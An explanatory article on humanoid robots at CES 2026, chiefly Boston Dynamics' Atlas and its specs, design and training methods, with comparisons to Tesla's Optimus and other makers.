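# Humanoid robots at CES 2026 and the race between Boston Dynamics, Tesla and rivals

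## What are humanoid robots, and who was building them before CES 2026?

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and a head, usually on two legs and sometimes on wheels. Engineers have built them for decades, mostly for research. In the 2020s car makers, AI companies and many start-ups began to develop them as products, first for factories and warehouses and later, the companies hope, for homes. The argument for the human shape is that stairs, shelves, door handles and hand tools fit human bodies, so a robot of roughly the same build could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the humanoid Atlas, makes a similar argument, but adds that a robot's joints can move further than a human's. Some observers doubt that the shape will suit most jobs. Alex Panas of the consultancy McKinsey, who helped lead a robotics panel at the CES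 trade show in January 2026, said that some applications may look humanoid and others may not.

CES is an annual trade show in Las Vegas, held each January, where technology companies present new products to buyers, investors and the press. At a news conference there on January 5, 2026, Boston Dynamics and its owner, the South Korean car maker Hyundai, showed Atlas to a live audience for the first time. Leading robot makers rarely demonstrate their humanoids live. WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026) explains that a fumble on stage can bring bad publicity, while a video lets a company edit out failures. One of Russia's first humanoids had fallen on its face two months earlier. Atlas made no visible mistakes in its few minutes on stage, but an engineer was piloting it from nearby, so the walk was better evidence of what the robot's body could do than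 of its ability to act alone.

### Joints, motors and loads

An actuator is the motor, gears and electronics that move one joint. A car's power window uses a simpler version, in which gears convert the fast, weak spin of a small motor into a slow, strong push. A humanoid needs an actuator at every powered joint, and each one adds weight that other actuators have to carry.

A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways its joints can move. A hinged door has one. A human shoulder has three, since the arm can swing forward, lift sideways and twist. The human hand has about 27, which is a large part of why robot hands are hard to build. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, had 11 in each hand in 2023, and Tesla showed a new hand with 22 in November 2024. A higher count is not always better, because each extra joint adds something to power, control and repair. The first Atlas, in 2013, had 28, while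 the Atlas that ran an obstacle course in 2021 had only 20.

Payload is the weight a robot can lift or carry. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) cites a demonstration in which Atlas picked up and carried a 23-kilogram compact refrigerator, about the weight of a full suitcase at the usual airline limit. A single payload figure leaves out how far from its body a robot can hold the load and how often it can lift it. Like a person, a robot may be able to hold a heavy box against its chest but be unable to hold it at arm's length or lift it every minute for eight hours.

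### Who or what controls the movement

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, a method Quartz traces to the 1940s. Today the operator may wear a virtual-reality headset, or a motion-capture suit that lets the robot's arms copy the operator's. In a pre-programmed routine, the robot replays a fixed sequence of movements. An autonomous robot uses its own sensors to choose and carry out its movements, with no person steering. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns away from a chair leg is a simple example.

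A humanoid picking up a cup may move its arm along exactly the same path whether it is replaying a programmed motion, acting autonomously or being controlled by a person, so a video of the arm would look the same in all three cases. If somebody moves the cup halfway through, the pre-programmed arm will miss it, but a good autonomous system and a good operator would both follow it. To tell those two apart, a viewer has to know whether a person was at the controls, which the video doesn't usually show.

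Robot videos sometimes reveal by accident that a person is controlling the robot. In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the frame making the same motions as the robot. Other companies then began to label their videos. The Chinese maker Astribot, for example, added a notice that it had not used teleoperation, or remote control by a person.

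Viewers also tend to mistake smooth, athletic movement for intelligence, though it is what a rehearsed routine does best. On Science Friday, the journalist James Vincent described this kind of robot as a "blind gymnast", a phrase he borrowed from Nvidia's director of robotics. It can do a perfect backflip but cannot adapt to the room it is in. Real autonomy can be dull to watch. When the British company Humanoid released a video of its robots slowly bagging groceries, Gizmodo attributed the pace to the robots working out their movements as they went. The human shape makes it even easier to misjudge a robot. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, points out that a dance move by a bare robot arm just seems "cool", while the same move by a humanoid leads people to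 assume much more.

One robot can combine several kinds of control at once. The best-known example is Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, where Optimus robots walked among the guests, served them and chatted. According to the NeuroLogica Blog (2024), a person could not have teleoperated the walking, because balance requires constant small corrections based on information that a remote operator doesn't have. Once the robots were in position, however, people remotely controlled the robots' upper bodies. A roboticist cited by the blog said that he and his colleagues could tell at once from the way the robots moved, so experts have some chance of detecting teleoperation. Control of Atlas at CES was presumably divided in a similar way, with the pilot choosing where it went and the robot's own software keeping it upright.

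Clear labels on robot makers' videos would settle most questions about whether a person is steering the robot, but labelling is still inconsistent. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of the makers' own videos in October 2026. Three, all from the American company Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. Five, including three from Boston Dynamics, did not specify either way, and none disclosed that a person was steering. The survey is small and comes from a little-known site, and a label is only the company's own claim. Still, the results suggest that companies often don't state how a robot is controlled, and that this silence should not count as a claim of autonomy.

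### Boston Dynamics and Atlas

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and for years the company relied on defense contracts. ITPro's *Hyundai completes Boston Dynamics acquisition* reports that Google bought the company in 2013 and that Google's parent, Alphabet, sold it to the Japanese technology group SoftBank in 2017. Hyundai agreed to buy a controlling stake in December 2020 and completed the deal in June 2021. It took 80 percent and SoftBank kept 20. Boston Dynamics (2021) announced that the deal valued the whole company at $1.1 billion.

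SoftBank's share later shrank to 9.65 percent as Hyundai put in more money. In July 2026 SoftBank exercised its right to sell that remainder to the Hyundai side. *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026) lists the other owners as a joint investment firm of Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis (56.3 percent), the group's executive chair, Chung Euisun (22.5 percent), and the affiliate Hyundai Glovis (11.25 percent). Nam reports an estimated price of about 500 billion won for SoftBank's stake, which would value the whole company at a little over 5 trillion won. Securities firms have valued it at up to 100 trillion won. The terms are not public, and an old contract may have held the price down, but a twentyfold gap suggests that valuations of humanoid businesses are still very uncertain. Hyundai's own statement was more careful than the headlines, saying that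 shareholders were "pursuing" the purchase and still needed approvals.

Atlas dates from 2013. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for most of the work and wanted a robot for search and rescue in places too dangerous for people. Boston Dynamics developed it from PETMAN, its earlier humanoid for testing protective clothing. Atlas was hydraulic, so fluid under pressure drove its joints, as in the arm of an excavator. Hydraulics produce a lot of force for their size, but they are noisy and need constant upkeep. At DARPA's robotics contest in 2015, where the tasks included driving a vehicle, opening a door and closing a valve, a team using Atlas finished second to a South Korean robot. Most people know Atlas from later videos in which it did a backflip (2017), danced (2020) and vaulted through a parkour course (2021). It remained a research robot and never had a commercial job.

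Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas on April 16, 2024, and announced a fully electric version the next day. In the video that CBS News (2024) described, the new robot lies on a mat, contorts its limbs and gets up. New electric actuators made the change possible because they could match the hydraulic system's force. Boston Dynamics now presented Atlas as a product for industry and planned to test it over several years with a small group of customers, starting with Hyundai.

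The company had some reason for confidence. It had been selling Spot, its four-legged robot, since 2020 and counted more than 1,500 deployments by the time of the announcement. It also sold Stretch, a warehouse robot. Few rivals had as much experience keeping legged robots running at customers' sites. That experience only partly applies to factory humanoids, which have to handle objects much more than Spot does on an inspection round.

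### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla announced its humanoid on August 19, 2021, at an event called AI Day. Musk said the machine would do boring, repetitive and dangerous work and would run on the AI system from Tesla's self-driving cars. Tesla had no robot to show, and the figure on stage was a person in a bodysuit. Gizmodo's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics May Have Just Stolen the Robot Factory Narrative* brought this up again when Atlas appeared at CES.

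Tesla showed real prototypes in September 2022. One walked on stage and waved, while a sleeker one could not yet stand and was wheeled out on a support. Some engineers thought Tesla had done a remarkable amount in a year, while others saw little that competitors had not already done. A second generation, slimmer and with better hands, came in December 2023, and in May 2024 Tesla released footage of Optimus doing tasks in one of its factories. In October 2024 Tesla showed off Optimus robots that were teleoperated. The program's head, Milan Kovac, resigned in June 2025, and Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot teams, took over. In December 2025 Optimus was handing out popcorn and posing for photographs in London and Berlin.

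Musk had predicted much faster progress than this. In April 2022 he hoped to have the robot ready for production in 2023. In April 2024 he said it would be doing factory tasks by the end of that year, and in June he spoke of having more than 1,000 robots at work in Tesla's own facilities. In July, Reuters reported in *Tesla to have humanoid robots for internal use next year, Musk says* (2024) that Tesla would now have robots in "low production" for its own use in 2025 and, "hopefully", in high production for other companies in 2026. When CES opened in January 2026, Gizmodo noted that he had pushed the start back again.

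Chris Walti, who led the Optimus team until 2022, said in 2025 that humanoids were a problem several orders of magnitude harder than self-driving cars. He knew the program from the inside, but he also had a commercial interest in the claim, because he had left to found a company that makes factory robots without the human shape.

Musk also has a financial tie to the robot. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for him of about 424 million shares, roughly 12 percent of the company, in twelve equal parts. Each part requires Tesla to reach a certain market value and meet a certain number of operational goals (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2025). The first requires a value of $2 trillion and any one of the twelve goals. The last requires $8.5 trillion, at which point 12 percent of the company would be worth about $1 trillion, which is why the press calls the award the trillion-dollar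 pay package. Tesla was worth just over $1 trillion when it put the plan to shareholders.

One of the twelve goals is one million Optimus robots. R&D World lists the others as 20 million vehicles, 10 million paid subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, one million robotaxis and a series of profit targets rising to $400 billion a year. Musk could therefore collect the early parts of the award without delivering any robots, but he needs the million to receive all of it. Teslarati describes the target as robots "delivered", which does not measure whether they do useful work.

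### The other makers

The best-known Chinese maker is Unitree, of Hangzhou. Wang Xingxing founded it in 2016, at 26, and moved from robot dogs to humanoids such as the G1. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) traces Wang's interest in robots to the age of ten, when he saw Raibert's MIT experiments on television. AgiBot, founded in Shanghai in 2023, is already one of Unitree's main rivals. UBTech, from Shenzhen, is listed in Hong Kong and aims its Walker robots at factories.

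Among the Western companies, Figure has raised the most money. Brett Adcock founded it in California in 2022, and by late 2025 investors valued it at $39 billion. According to Campbell, Figure's second model helped assemble 30,000 cars at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025. Agility Robotics, which came out of Oregon State University in 2015, makes Digit, a robot that moves goods in warehouses and factories. Its customers include Toyota and the Latin American online retailer Mercado Libre. 1X, which began in Norway, makes NEO, a humanoid for the home.

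## What did Boston Dynamics show at CES, and what can the new Atlas do?

Hyundai opened its January 5, 2026 news conference in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom with a group of Spot robots dancing to a K-pop song. Zack Jackowski, the general manager for Atlas at Boston Dynamics, then welcomed the humanoid to the stage. According to WBUR, the robot got up from the floor and walked smoothly for several minutes, waving now and then and turning its head much further than a person could. Crowe (2026), in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*, reports that it also spun and bent, and calls the demonstration "low-key". At the end, the robot swung its arms toward a second Atlas, which was blue and had a slightly different shape.

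The prototype, an electric research robot from 2024, walked at the show while an engineer piloted it. Jackowski said that Atlas will move around on its own in real use. The blue Atlas, the product version that the company plans to sell, appeared on stage only as a static model.

### What a few minutes on stage can prove

The demonstration is good evidence that the prototype can walk and keep its balance. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* notes that the prototype can get up from the floor using only its feet, which requires bringing its whole weight over two small feet without tipping. Spinning, bending and waving make balance even harder because they shift its center of mass.

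The CES appearance is weaker evidence of reliability because it was a single run. A robot that fell in one of every ten appearances would have a 90 percent chance of getting through any one of them. James Kuzio, who leads the team behind the robot's computer and sensors, said in Boston Dynamics' March 2026 hardware webinar that "in the lab, robots fall all the time."

The prototype carried nothing during its few minutes on stage, so the demonstration didn't test its hands or show whether it could work a full factory shift. Visitors had a better chance to judge its autonomy at the company's booth, where Crowe reports that Boston Dynamics ran both autonomous and teleoperated demonstrations during the week.

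### The product version on paper

All the main figures for the product version come from the company. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists the following:

| Property | Company's figure |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.9 m, 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 56 |
| Reach | 2.3 m |
| Payload | 50 kg for an instant, 30 kg sustained, 20 kg with one hand |
| Battery life | 4 hours, or 2 hours with heavy lifting |
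| Battery change | 3 minutes, without human help |
| Charging time | 1.5 hours |
| Working temperature | −20 to 40 °C |
| Protection | IP67 (dust-tight, survives a short time under water) |
| Safety | Detects people, works without a fence |
| Control modes | Autonomous, teleoperated with a virtual-reality headset, tablet |

According to its spec sheet, Atlas can lift 50 kilograms momentarily and 30 kilograms repeatedly. Factories mostly need repeated lifting, but Boston Dynamics (2026) gave only the 50-kilogram figure in its press release, and reports such as TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product* (2026) repeated it.

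The sheet is dated December 23, 2025, and the design was still changing after that. The press release announced production would begin immediately, but in March Kuzio said the company was on its fifth version of a humanoid head and would certainly go through a sixth and a seventh before the product shipped. The head holds the robot's computer, which his team was still trying to make both powerful and waterproof. The IP67 rating was therefore at least partly a goal, and it seems sensible to treat the other figures with similar caution until someone outside the company measures them.

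The product version of Atlas is taller than the prototype but no heavier. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* lists the prototype at 1.75 meters and 90 kilograms. In a July 2026 Boston Dynamics webinar on human-robot interaction, the company's designers said Atlas is probably among the largest and heaviest humanoids anywhere because they chose to build it for heavy, repetitive jobs in the car industry and leave the home for later.

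The sheet does not define "reach". The 2.3-meter figure is probably how high Atlas can raise its hands, since a robot 1.9 meters tall can't have arms that long.

Atlas carries two batteries, so one can power the robot while it changes the other. The engineers had considered a built-in battery with fast charging, but a whole fleet charging quickly would draw a great deal of power. Hyundai also wants to use Atlas eventually in general assembly, where workers fit parts into the car and the line has practically no downtime for charging. Under heavy lifting, a set of batteries lasts two hours. If the listed charging time of an hour and a half covers a full set, one spare set per robot would be enough. The robot would lose about three minutes to battery changes in every two hours, plus the walk to the charging station. The drawback is that the batteries have to sit on the outside of the body, where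 Atlas can reach them.

Factories usually cage large robot arms because an ordinary arm will keep moving even if someone is in the way. Atlas instead relies on detecting people, with cameras all around its head. In July, its designers said Atlas will turn its head toward anyone who comes within 2 meters, blink a light and probably pause. Within 1 meter, it will start to make itself safe, perhaps by putting down its load, standing still or slowly lowering its body. A two-legged robot needs a procedure like this because it would collapse if somebody cut its power.

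Pausing reduces the robot's working time. Anyone who comes within 2 meters, an area of about 12.6 square meters, may stop the robot, and people at neighboring workstations could easily stand that close. The designers called the distance purposely conservative and expect to reduce it. They also said they set out to build a detection system that could pass safety certification, which does not mean it has been certified.

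Atlas should normally work autonomously, but an operator can also drive it to a new place with a handheld controller or control it directly through a headset, for example to teach it a new skill. If the Wi-Fi fails, the robot may be unable to start its next task, but it should still be able to walk safely back to its dock using its onboard software.

### Why 50 kilograms is demanding

Torque is the turning effect of a force on a joint. For a weight at the end of a horizontal arm, it is

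torque = mass × gravity × distance

with mass in kilograms, gravity as 9.8 meters per second squared, and distance in meters from the joint to the load. The result is in newton-meters. The spec sheet gives no arm length, so suppose that Atlas's hands are 0.7 meters from its shoulders when it holds its arms straight out, about the same as for a tall man. If it holds 50 kilograms in both hands, each shoulder supports 25 kilograms, and the torque is 25 × 9.8 × 0.7, or about 172 newton-meters. A mechanic tightens the wheel nuts of a typical car to something like 110. Each shoulder would have to exert one and a half times as much for as long as the robot held the load.

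| Load | Distance from shoulder | Torque at each working shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg in two hands, arms straight out | 0.7 m | 172 newton-meters |
| 50 kg in two hands, close to the chest | 0.25 m | 61 newton-meters |
| 30 kg in two hands, arms straight out | 0.7 m | 103 newton-meters |
| 20 kg in one hand, arm straight out | 0.7 m | 137 newton-meters |

These numbers leave out the weight of the arms, which also pulls on the shoulders. They apply only when the load is still. If Atlas accelerates the load upward at 2 meters per second squared, every number rises by about a fifth.

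The robot also has to avoid falling over. A 90-kilogram robot holding 50 kilograms 0.7 meters in front of the middle of its feet would need its own center of mass about 39 centimeters behind the middle to balance (50 × 0.7 ÷ 90). The length of its feet means it could lean back somewhat less, but it would still have to lean a long way. With the load only 0.25 meters in front, about 14 centimeters is enough.

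Heat also limits how much Atlas can carry. An electric motor draws current to hold up a weight even when nothing moves, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Since torque is roughly proportional to current, holding 50 kilograms produces about 2.8 times as much heat as holding 30 kilograms in the same position. This probably explains much of the gap between the momentary and sustained payloads. The old hydraulic Atlas could use fluid pressure to keep a joint stiff. The Robot Report's analysis of a video of the electric prototype points out that the new robot's motors have to make constant corrections instead, and that it was not always steady when it moved heavy objects.

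The best public evidence of the new Atlas's strength is the refrigerator demonstration Boston Dynamics carried out within weeks of CES. In *Training a humanoid robot for hard work*, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi explain that they trained the control software on loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms). They then filled the refrigerator with objects from around the lab, which could shift during the lift. Atlas still moved it at a total weight of more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms), close to the 50-kilogram maximum on the spec sheet. Atlas held the refrigerator against its body, with its arms and torso sharing the weight. The test makes the 50-kilogram figure believable for that sort of lift, but it does not show that Atlas could hold the same weight at arm's length.

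### Two types of motor for the whole body

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, Atlas's body uses only two types of actuator, whereas earlier Atlas robots had specialized ones for different joints. In the March webinar, the hardware engineers said each robot has roughly 10 actuators of one type and 13 of the other. Even a small batch of robots therefore contains dozens of copies of the same actuator, which helps the engineers find its faults sooner. Larger orders also lower the price. Customers can stock just two types of spare actuator and, because the left and right arms are identical, one spare arm for both sides. The legs are also identical.

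This approach needs an actuator strong enough for the hip and compact enough for the ankle. The engineers said theirs perform two to five times better than anything they could buy, depending on the measure, but they gave no test results with the claim.

Sharing parts also means a small change to one part affects the whole robot. If the actuator gets slightly bigger, the robot's height grows by about four times as much, because several actuators are stacked vertically. Some joints presumably also have larger motors than they need.

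Powerful motors in a small space also get hot. The engineers shaped the outside of the arms and legs into metal fins, which release heat into the surrounding air, and put the only fan in the head. Having no fans on the joints makes the robot simpler and quieter, but it reduces the cooling margin in a hot factory. If the surface of a motor can safely reach 80 °C, for example, it sheds roughly a third less heat in air at 40 °C than at 20 °C. The engineers said they had done extensive analysis to make sure every actuator would stay cool enough in industrial conditions.

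The fins take up room and can be hot to the touch. The team also wanted a gap of at least an inch (2.5 centimeters) wherever the robot might trap someone's hand. To leave that gap at the knees and elbows, the designers mounted the lower part of each limb to the side of the upper part. This makes the robot wider and accounts for much of its odd appearance.

All the actuators in Atlas's body are rotary, so they turn its joints directly. A linear actuator pushes and pulls like a piston. It can deliver a lot of force and fits neatly along a limb, but its stroke is limited and its leverage changes as the joint bends. Rotary actuators are easier to simulate accurately, which is useful because Atlas practices movements in simulation before trying them physically. They also make the joints bulkier, and Boston Dynamics' designers call the result "big chunky joints".

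A rotary joint can keep turning in one direction as long as no cable crosses it. Rodriguez and colleagues say they removed all the cables that crossed joints, which they consider the main cause of hardware failures in actuators. They do not explain how power and data cross the joints instead. One common method is to use sliding electrical contacts, known as slip rings.

Full rotation lets Atlas pick up a part in front of it, swing its torso around and put the part down behind it without moving its feet. The feet are the same at the front and back, so it can then walk off in either direction. This could save a lot of steps in a cramped workstation. The prototype could already turn its arms, head and torso through 360 degrees. But people may struggle to predict what a robot will do next if its knees bend both ways. The designers acknowledged that some viewers find these movements disturbing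 at first, and they believe people's trust in the robot is based on predictability.

The hydraulic Atlas had no movable head, and Boston Dynamics debated whether to give the electric one a head, because it would add two degrees of freedom and therefore more joints that can fail. The head gives the cameras a good view in all directions, and people nearby can often tell from its position what the robot is about to reach for. The designers originally wanted the neck to tilt so that Atlas could nod at people, but the tilt turned out to also help it look down at its feet and up at high shelves.

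### A hand without a little finger

The product version at CES had a new four-fingered hand. Boston Dynamics' *Ask a roboticist* describes an earlier gripper with seven degrees of freedom, plus touch sensors and palm cameras that help Atlas detect when it is losing its grip on an object or has dropped it. The company would like to match the dexterity of a human hand, but Atlas's hand also has to lift heavy parts and survive when the robot hits a table or falls over.

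Alberto Rodriguez, Boston Dynamics' director of robot behavior, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off." *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) also quotes him as saying that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. IEEE Spectrum considers hands that fit everything into a human-sized shell good only for research and demonstrations for now.

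Boston Dynamics presented another version of Atlas's hand in October 2026. It has three fingers and a thumb, with 13 degrees of freedom (Губайловский, *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*). The company left out the little finger to make the hand simpler, more reliable and easier to mass-produce. Its engineers first tried living with four fingers themselves (Фокин, *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*, 2026). The hand can operate drills and grinders (Europa Press, *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas*, 2026).

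The new Atlas hand has 13 joints, less than half as many as a human hand and well below the 22 in Tesla's newer hand. Boston Dynamics is betting that a sturdy hand with fewer joints will be more useful in a factory than a delicate one with more. Drilling and grinding are reasonable tests of this choice because both shake the hand while it grips, but they reveal less about how it would handle fiddly jobs such as plugging in a cable. The new hand arrived well after the rest of the robot. For the refrigerator demonstration, Boston Dynamics still used grippers that had been in use for a year and a half and were strong enough to support the robot in a handstand.

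### Car suppliers and quick repairs

Jackowski said at the launch that every component of Atlas is compatible with the car industry's supply chains. Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, will supply the actuators. Car suppliers are used to making motors, gears and electronics in huge numbers with few defects, so Boston Dynamics can hope for lower prices and steadier quality than a start-up that orders small batches. But the arrangement makes Atlas dependent on one industrial group, and changing a part becomes expensive once a supplier has bought the machines to make it.

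That is awkward for a robot whose design is still changing. The hardware engineers said in March that they were designing a body in 2026 for behaviors they expected to be possible in 2028 or 2030. They expected to get some parts wrong, but because Atlas is modular, they hope to replace those parts without redesigning the rest.

The modules should also make repairs quicker. In its launch announcement, Boston Dynamics said a customer can replace any limb in under five minutes. The July webinar gave a design life of at least three years of continuous operation, with motors that customers can replace on site. The company also predicted that most customers would earn back their investment within two years. It gave no price with the prediction, and its first tests outside the Hyundai group were not due until 2027, so the estimate rested on little experience.

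### Parkour and useful work

At a CES panel, Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, played down the company's most famous videos. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) quotes him as saying that Boston Dynamics was already doing parkour for YouTube ten years earlier, but that "the hard stuff is useful work." He slightly exaggerates the time, since even the backflip dates only from 2017. Emphasizing useful work also suited Boston Dynamics, which had just launched a factory robot.

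Boston Dynamics still has its robots perform acrobatics. The new Atlas has done handstands and backflips, and in November 2026 the company released a video of an Atlas with wheels instead of feet jumping and spinning through 360 degrees. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that this tested the motors and whole-body control on a research robot that the company does not intend to sell. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly defend the handstands and backflips, arguing that a 90-kilogram robot can do them only if its motors cope well with heat, and that the practice helps it learn to recover from slips and falls.

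Such stunts test the robot's body, but in a factory, parts arrive in different shapes and positions, and people move things around. Playter told Crowe that the jobs left to automate are difficult "because the tasks vary so much", and that he expected AI to help with this.

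## How does a humanoid learn a factory job?

An ordinary factory robot repeats a path that an engineer has programmed. That works for welding, because every car body stops in the same place. Hyundai's first planned job for Atlas is parts sequencing, which means putting car parts in the order the assembly line needs them. A fixed path works badly for this job because the parts may lie in a bin at any angle, some on top of others, and no engineer can program a path for every arrangement.

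Humanoid makers therefore train neural networks to control the robot. People demonstrate the job and a network learns to imitate them, while the robot learns balance and whole-body movement by practicing in simulation. Engineers then try the job on the real robot, see where it fails and collect more demonstrations.

### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a neural network trains on recordings of people doing a task. Each recording contains the robot's sensor readings at every moment and the movement that the person commanded in response. The network receives the readings and predicts a movement, and the training software adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to what the person did. In the simplest version, the software tries to make this number as small as possible:

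error = average of (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)²

Boston Dynamics developed its networks for Atlas with the Toyota Research Institute, a laboratory of the Japanese car maker, and the two call them large behavior models. To record a demonstration, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the cameras in Atlas's head, and moves the robot's hands with handheld controllers. The robot's hands move the same distance as the operator's. The operator sees roughly what the network will later receive as input. If operators relied on something the cameras didn't capture, the network couldn't learn what their decisions depended on.

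At first, the operator could control Atlas only while it stood still. Boston Dynamics then put trackers on the operator's feet, so that the robot steps when the person steps. This made many more tasks possible, such as taking things out of a box on the floor, where Atlas has to set its feet wide apart and bend its knees to avoid hitting the box. Software called a model predictive controller keeps the robot upright, so the operator doesn't have to. It uses a physical model of the robot to calculate repeatedly how the next movements will affect its balance.

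Someone also has to check the recordings, because a network trained on clumsy grasps will copy them. Boston Dynamics relied heavily on tools for reviewing and filtering its data.

### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Developers often start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can connect the word "bracket" with the look of a bracket before it controls a robot. Demonstrations then teach it which movements go with which images and instructions.

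The large behavior model for Atlas has 450 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, making it small for a current AI model. It receives camera images 30 times a second, along with the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. From these it plans 48 movements covering the next 1.6 seconds, with target positions for the hands, feet, torso, neck and grippers. Atlas usually carries out the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds, and the model then makes a new plan from fresh images. The control software from the teleoperation system turns the target positions into joint movements.

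Planning in blocks gives smoother motion than choosing each movement separately, but it slows the robot's reactions. If a part slips just after the model has made a plan, up to 0.8 seconds may pass before a new plan takes the slip into account. Each movement in the plan has a time attached, so engineers can speed up the robot by playing the plan faster. Boston Dynamics found that Atlas could usually work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as its human demonstrator without doing noticeably worse, which is useful because people tend to work slowly through a headset.

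The simple error formula above has a flaw. Suppose half the demonstrators put an apple in a drawer with the robot's left arm and half with its right. The prediction with the smallest average error lies between the two, so both arms would move halfway and neither would pick up the apple. Boston Dynamics avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, the software blends each demonstration with random numbers:

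blend = (1 − t) × random numbers + t × demonstration

Here t runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the demonstration. The network learns which way to change the blend to get closer to a real demonstration. When the robot is working, the network starts from fresh random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a usable plan. Some starting points lead to the left arm and others to the right, but few lead to a mixture. *ODE Policy* (2026), which proposes a different way of generating movements, tests this choice with a two-armed robot that may use either arm to put an apple in a drawer. The paper compares how often the robot uses each arm with how often the demonstrators did.

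### Slow reasoning and fast control

Balance needs much faster reactions than planning does. A robot standing on its feet behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and if nothing corrects a small lean, the lean grows:

offset after time t = starting offset × cosh(t ÷ √(height ÷ gravity))

A robot's balance error grows almost exponentially if nothing corrects it. If the robot's center of mass is 1 meter above the floor and 1 centimeter too far forward, it will be about 6 centimeters too far forward after 0.8 seconds and about 75 after 1.6 seconds, when the robot is already falling. A model that makes a new plan every 0.8 seconds therefore can't keep a robot upright without a faster controller, which typically makes corrections hundreds of times a second.

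Deciding what to do next can take longer and benefits from a larger model. Google DeepMind paired a reasoning model with an action model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the July 2026 version. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, breaks the user's request into steps, passes each step to the action model and uses camera images to check whether the step succeeded. If it failed, the robot tries again. A task can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

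Checking is hard because the model has to recognize the moment when a step is finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3 percent accuracy on a test of finding such moments in video, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of a second does little harm when the model is checking whether a bracket has landed in its tray. Catching a part that is sliding out of the robot's fingers requires a much faster response, so the action model has to handle that.

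A large reasoning model may also run on a remote server, which is risky in a factory with patchy Wi-Fi. DeepMind therefore offers a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself.

### Practice in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error. It tries a movement, receives a score called a reward, and gradually shifts toward movements that score higher. A robot can learn to walk this way without anyone demonstrating how to balance. The reward might go up when the robot keeps to the desired speed and down when it wastes energy or falls.

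A robot falls often while it is learning, so engineers run this training in simulation, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies of the robot can practice at once. For the refrigerator lift in 2026, Boston Dynamics gave Atlas millions of hours of simulated practice, according to eWeek's *Boston Dynamics Trained Humanoid Robot for Millions of Hours*. A single robot would need more than a century for each million hours. Researchers can vary the object's weight and position, the friction and the strength of the motors between attempts. No simulation matches reality exactly, but a network that works in many slightly different simulations is more likely to work in the real world. Atlas later carried a heavier refrigerator than any in its training, which suggests that the variation worked.

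Engineers often use motion capture to define good movement for the network. They record a person, adapt the motion to the robot's proportions and reward the simulated robot for following it. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies this method to a simulated Unitree G1, which is 1.3 meters tall and has 29 degrees of freedom. An attempt fails if any tracked body part strays too far from the recorded motion. The researchers train the network in one simulator and test it in another, which checks that it has not merely learned to exploit the quirks of the first.

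Boston Dynamics has invested in this method too, announcing a joint reinforcement learning program for Atlas with the Robotics & AI Institute, a research organization (Boston Dynamics, 2025). The Atlas on wheels that made a spinning jump in November 2026 had learned the movement in simulation, and The Korea Times reports that the real robot landed it on the first attempt. That is good evidence that the simulation represents the robot's motors and weight accurately.

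Factory parts are harder to simulate than a robot's body, which is mostly rigid and has precisely known dimensions. Few simulators accurately model how a cable bends or how two oily brackets stick together. Rewards are also harder to write for hand work than for walking. Engineers therefore still tend to teach hands by demonstration and whole-body movement by reinforcement learning, although many laboratories now mix the two.

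### Finding out where it fails

A well-known weakness of imitation learning is that small errors build up. An error puts the robot in a position that no demonstrator was in, which makes its next prediction a little worse. Boston Dynamics ran into this with a job it calls Spot Workshop, in which Atlas empties a cart of parts for the robot dog Spot. Atlas folds the legs and puts them on a shelf, pulls out a low bin for the face plates, then turns and moves the remaining parts from another bin to a truck. The first versions of the model could not handle a part falling on the floor or the bin lid closing.

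The engineers solved this by having operators demonstrate how to recover from such mishaps and retraining the network, without having to change the program. The same network design learned to tie rope, spread a tablecloth and handle a 10-kilogram car tire, so it is clearly versatile. But Boston Dynamics doesn't say in its article how often any of these attempts succeeded, so its conclusion that "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it" is too optimistic.

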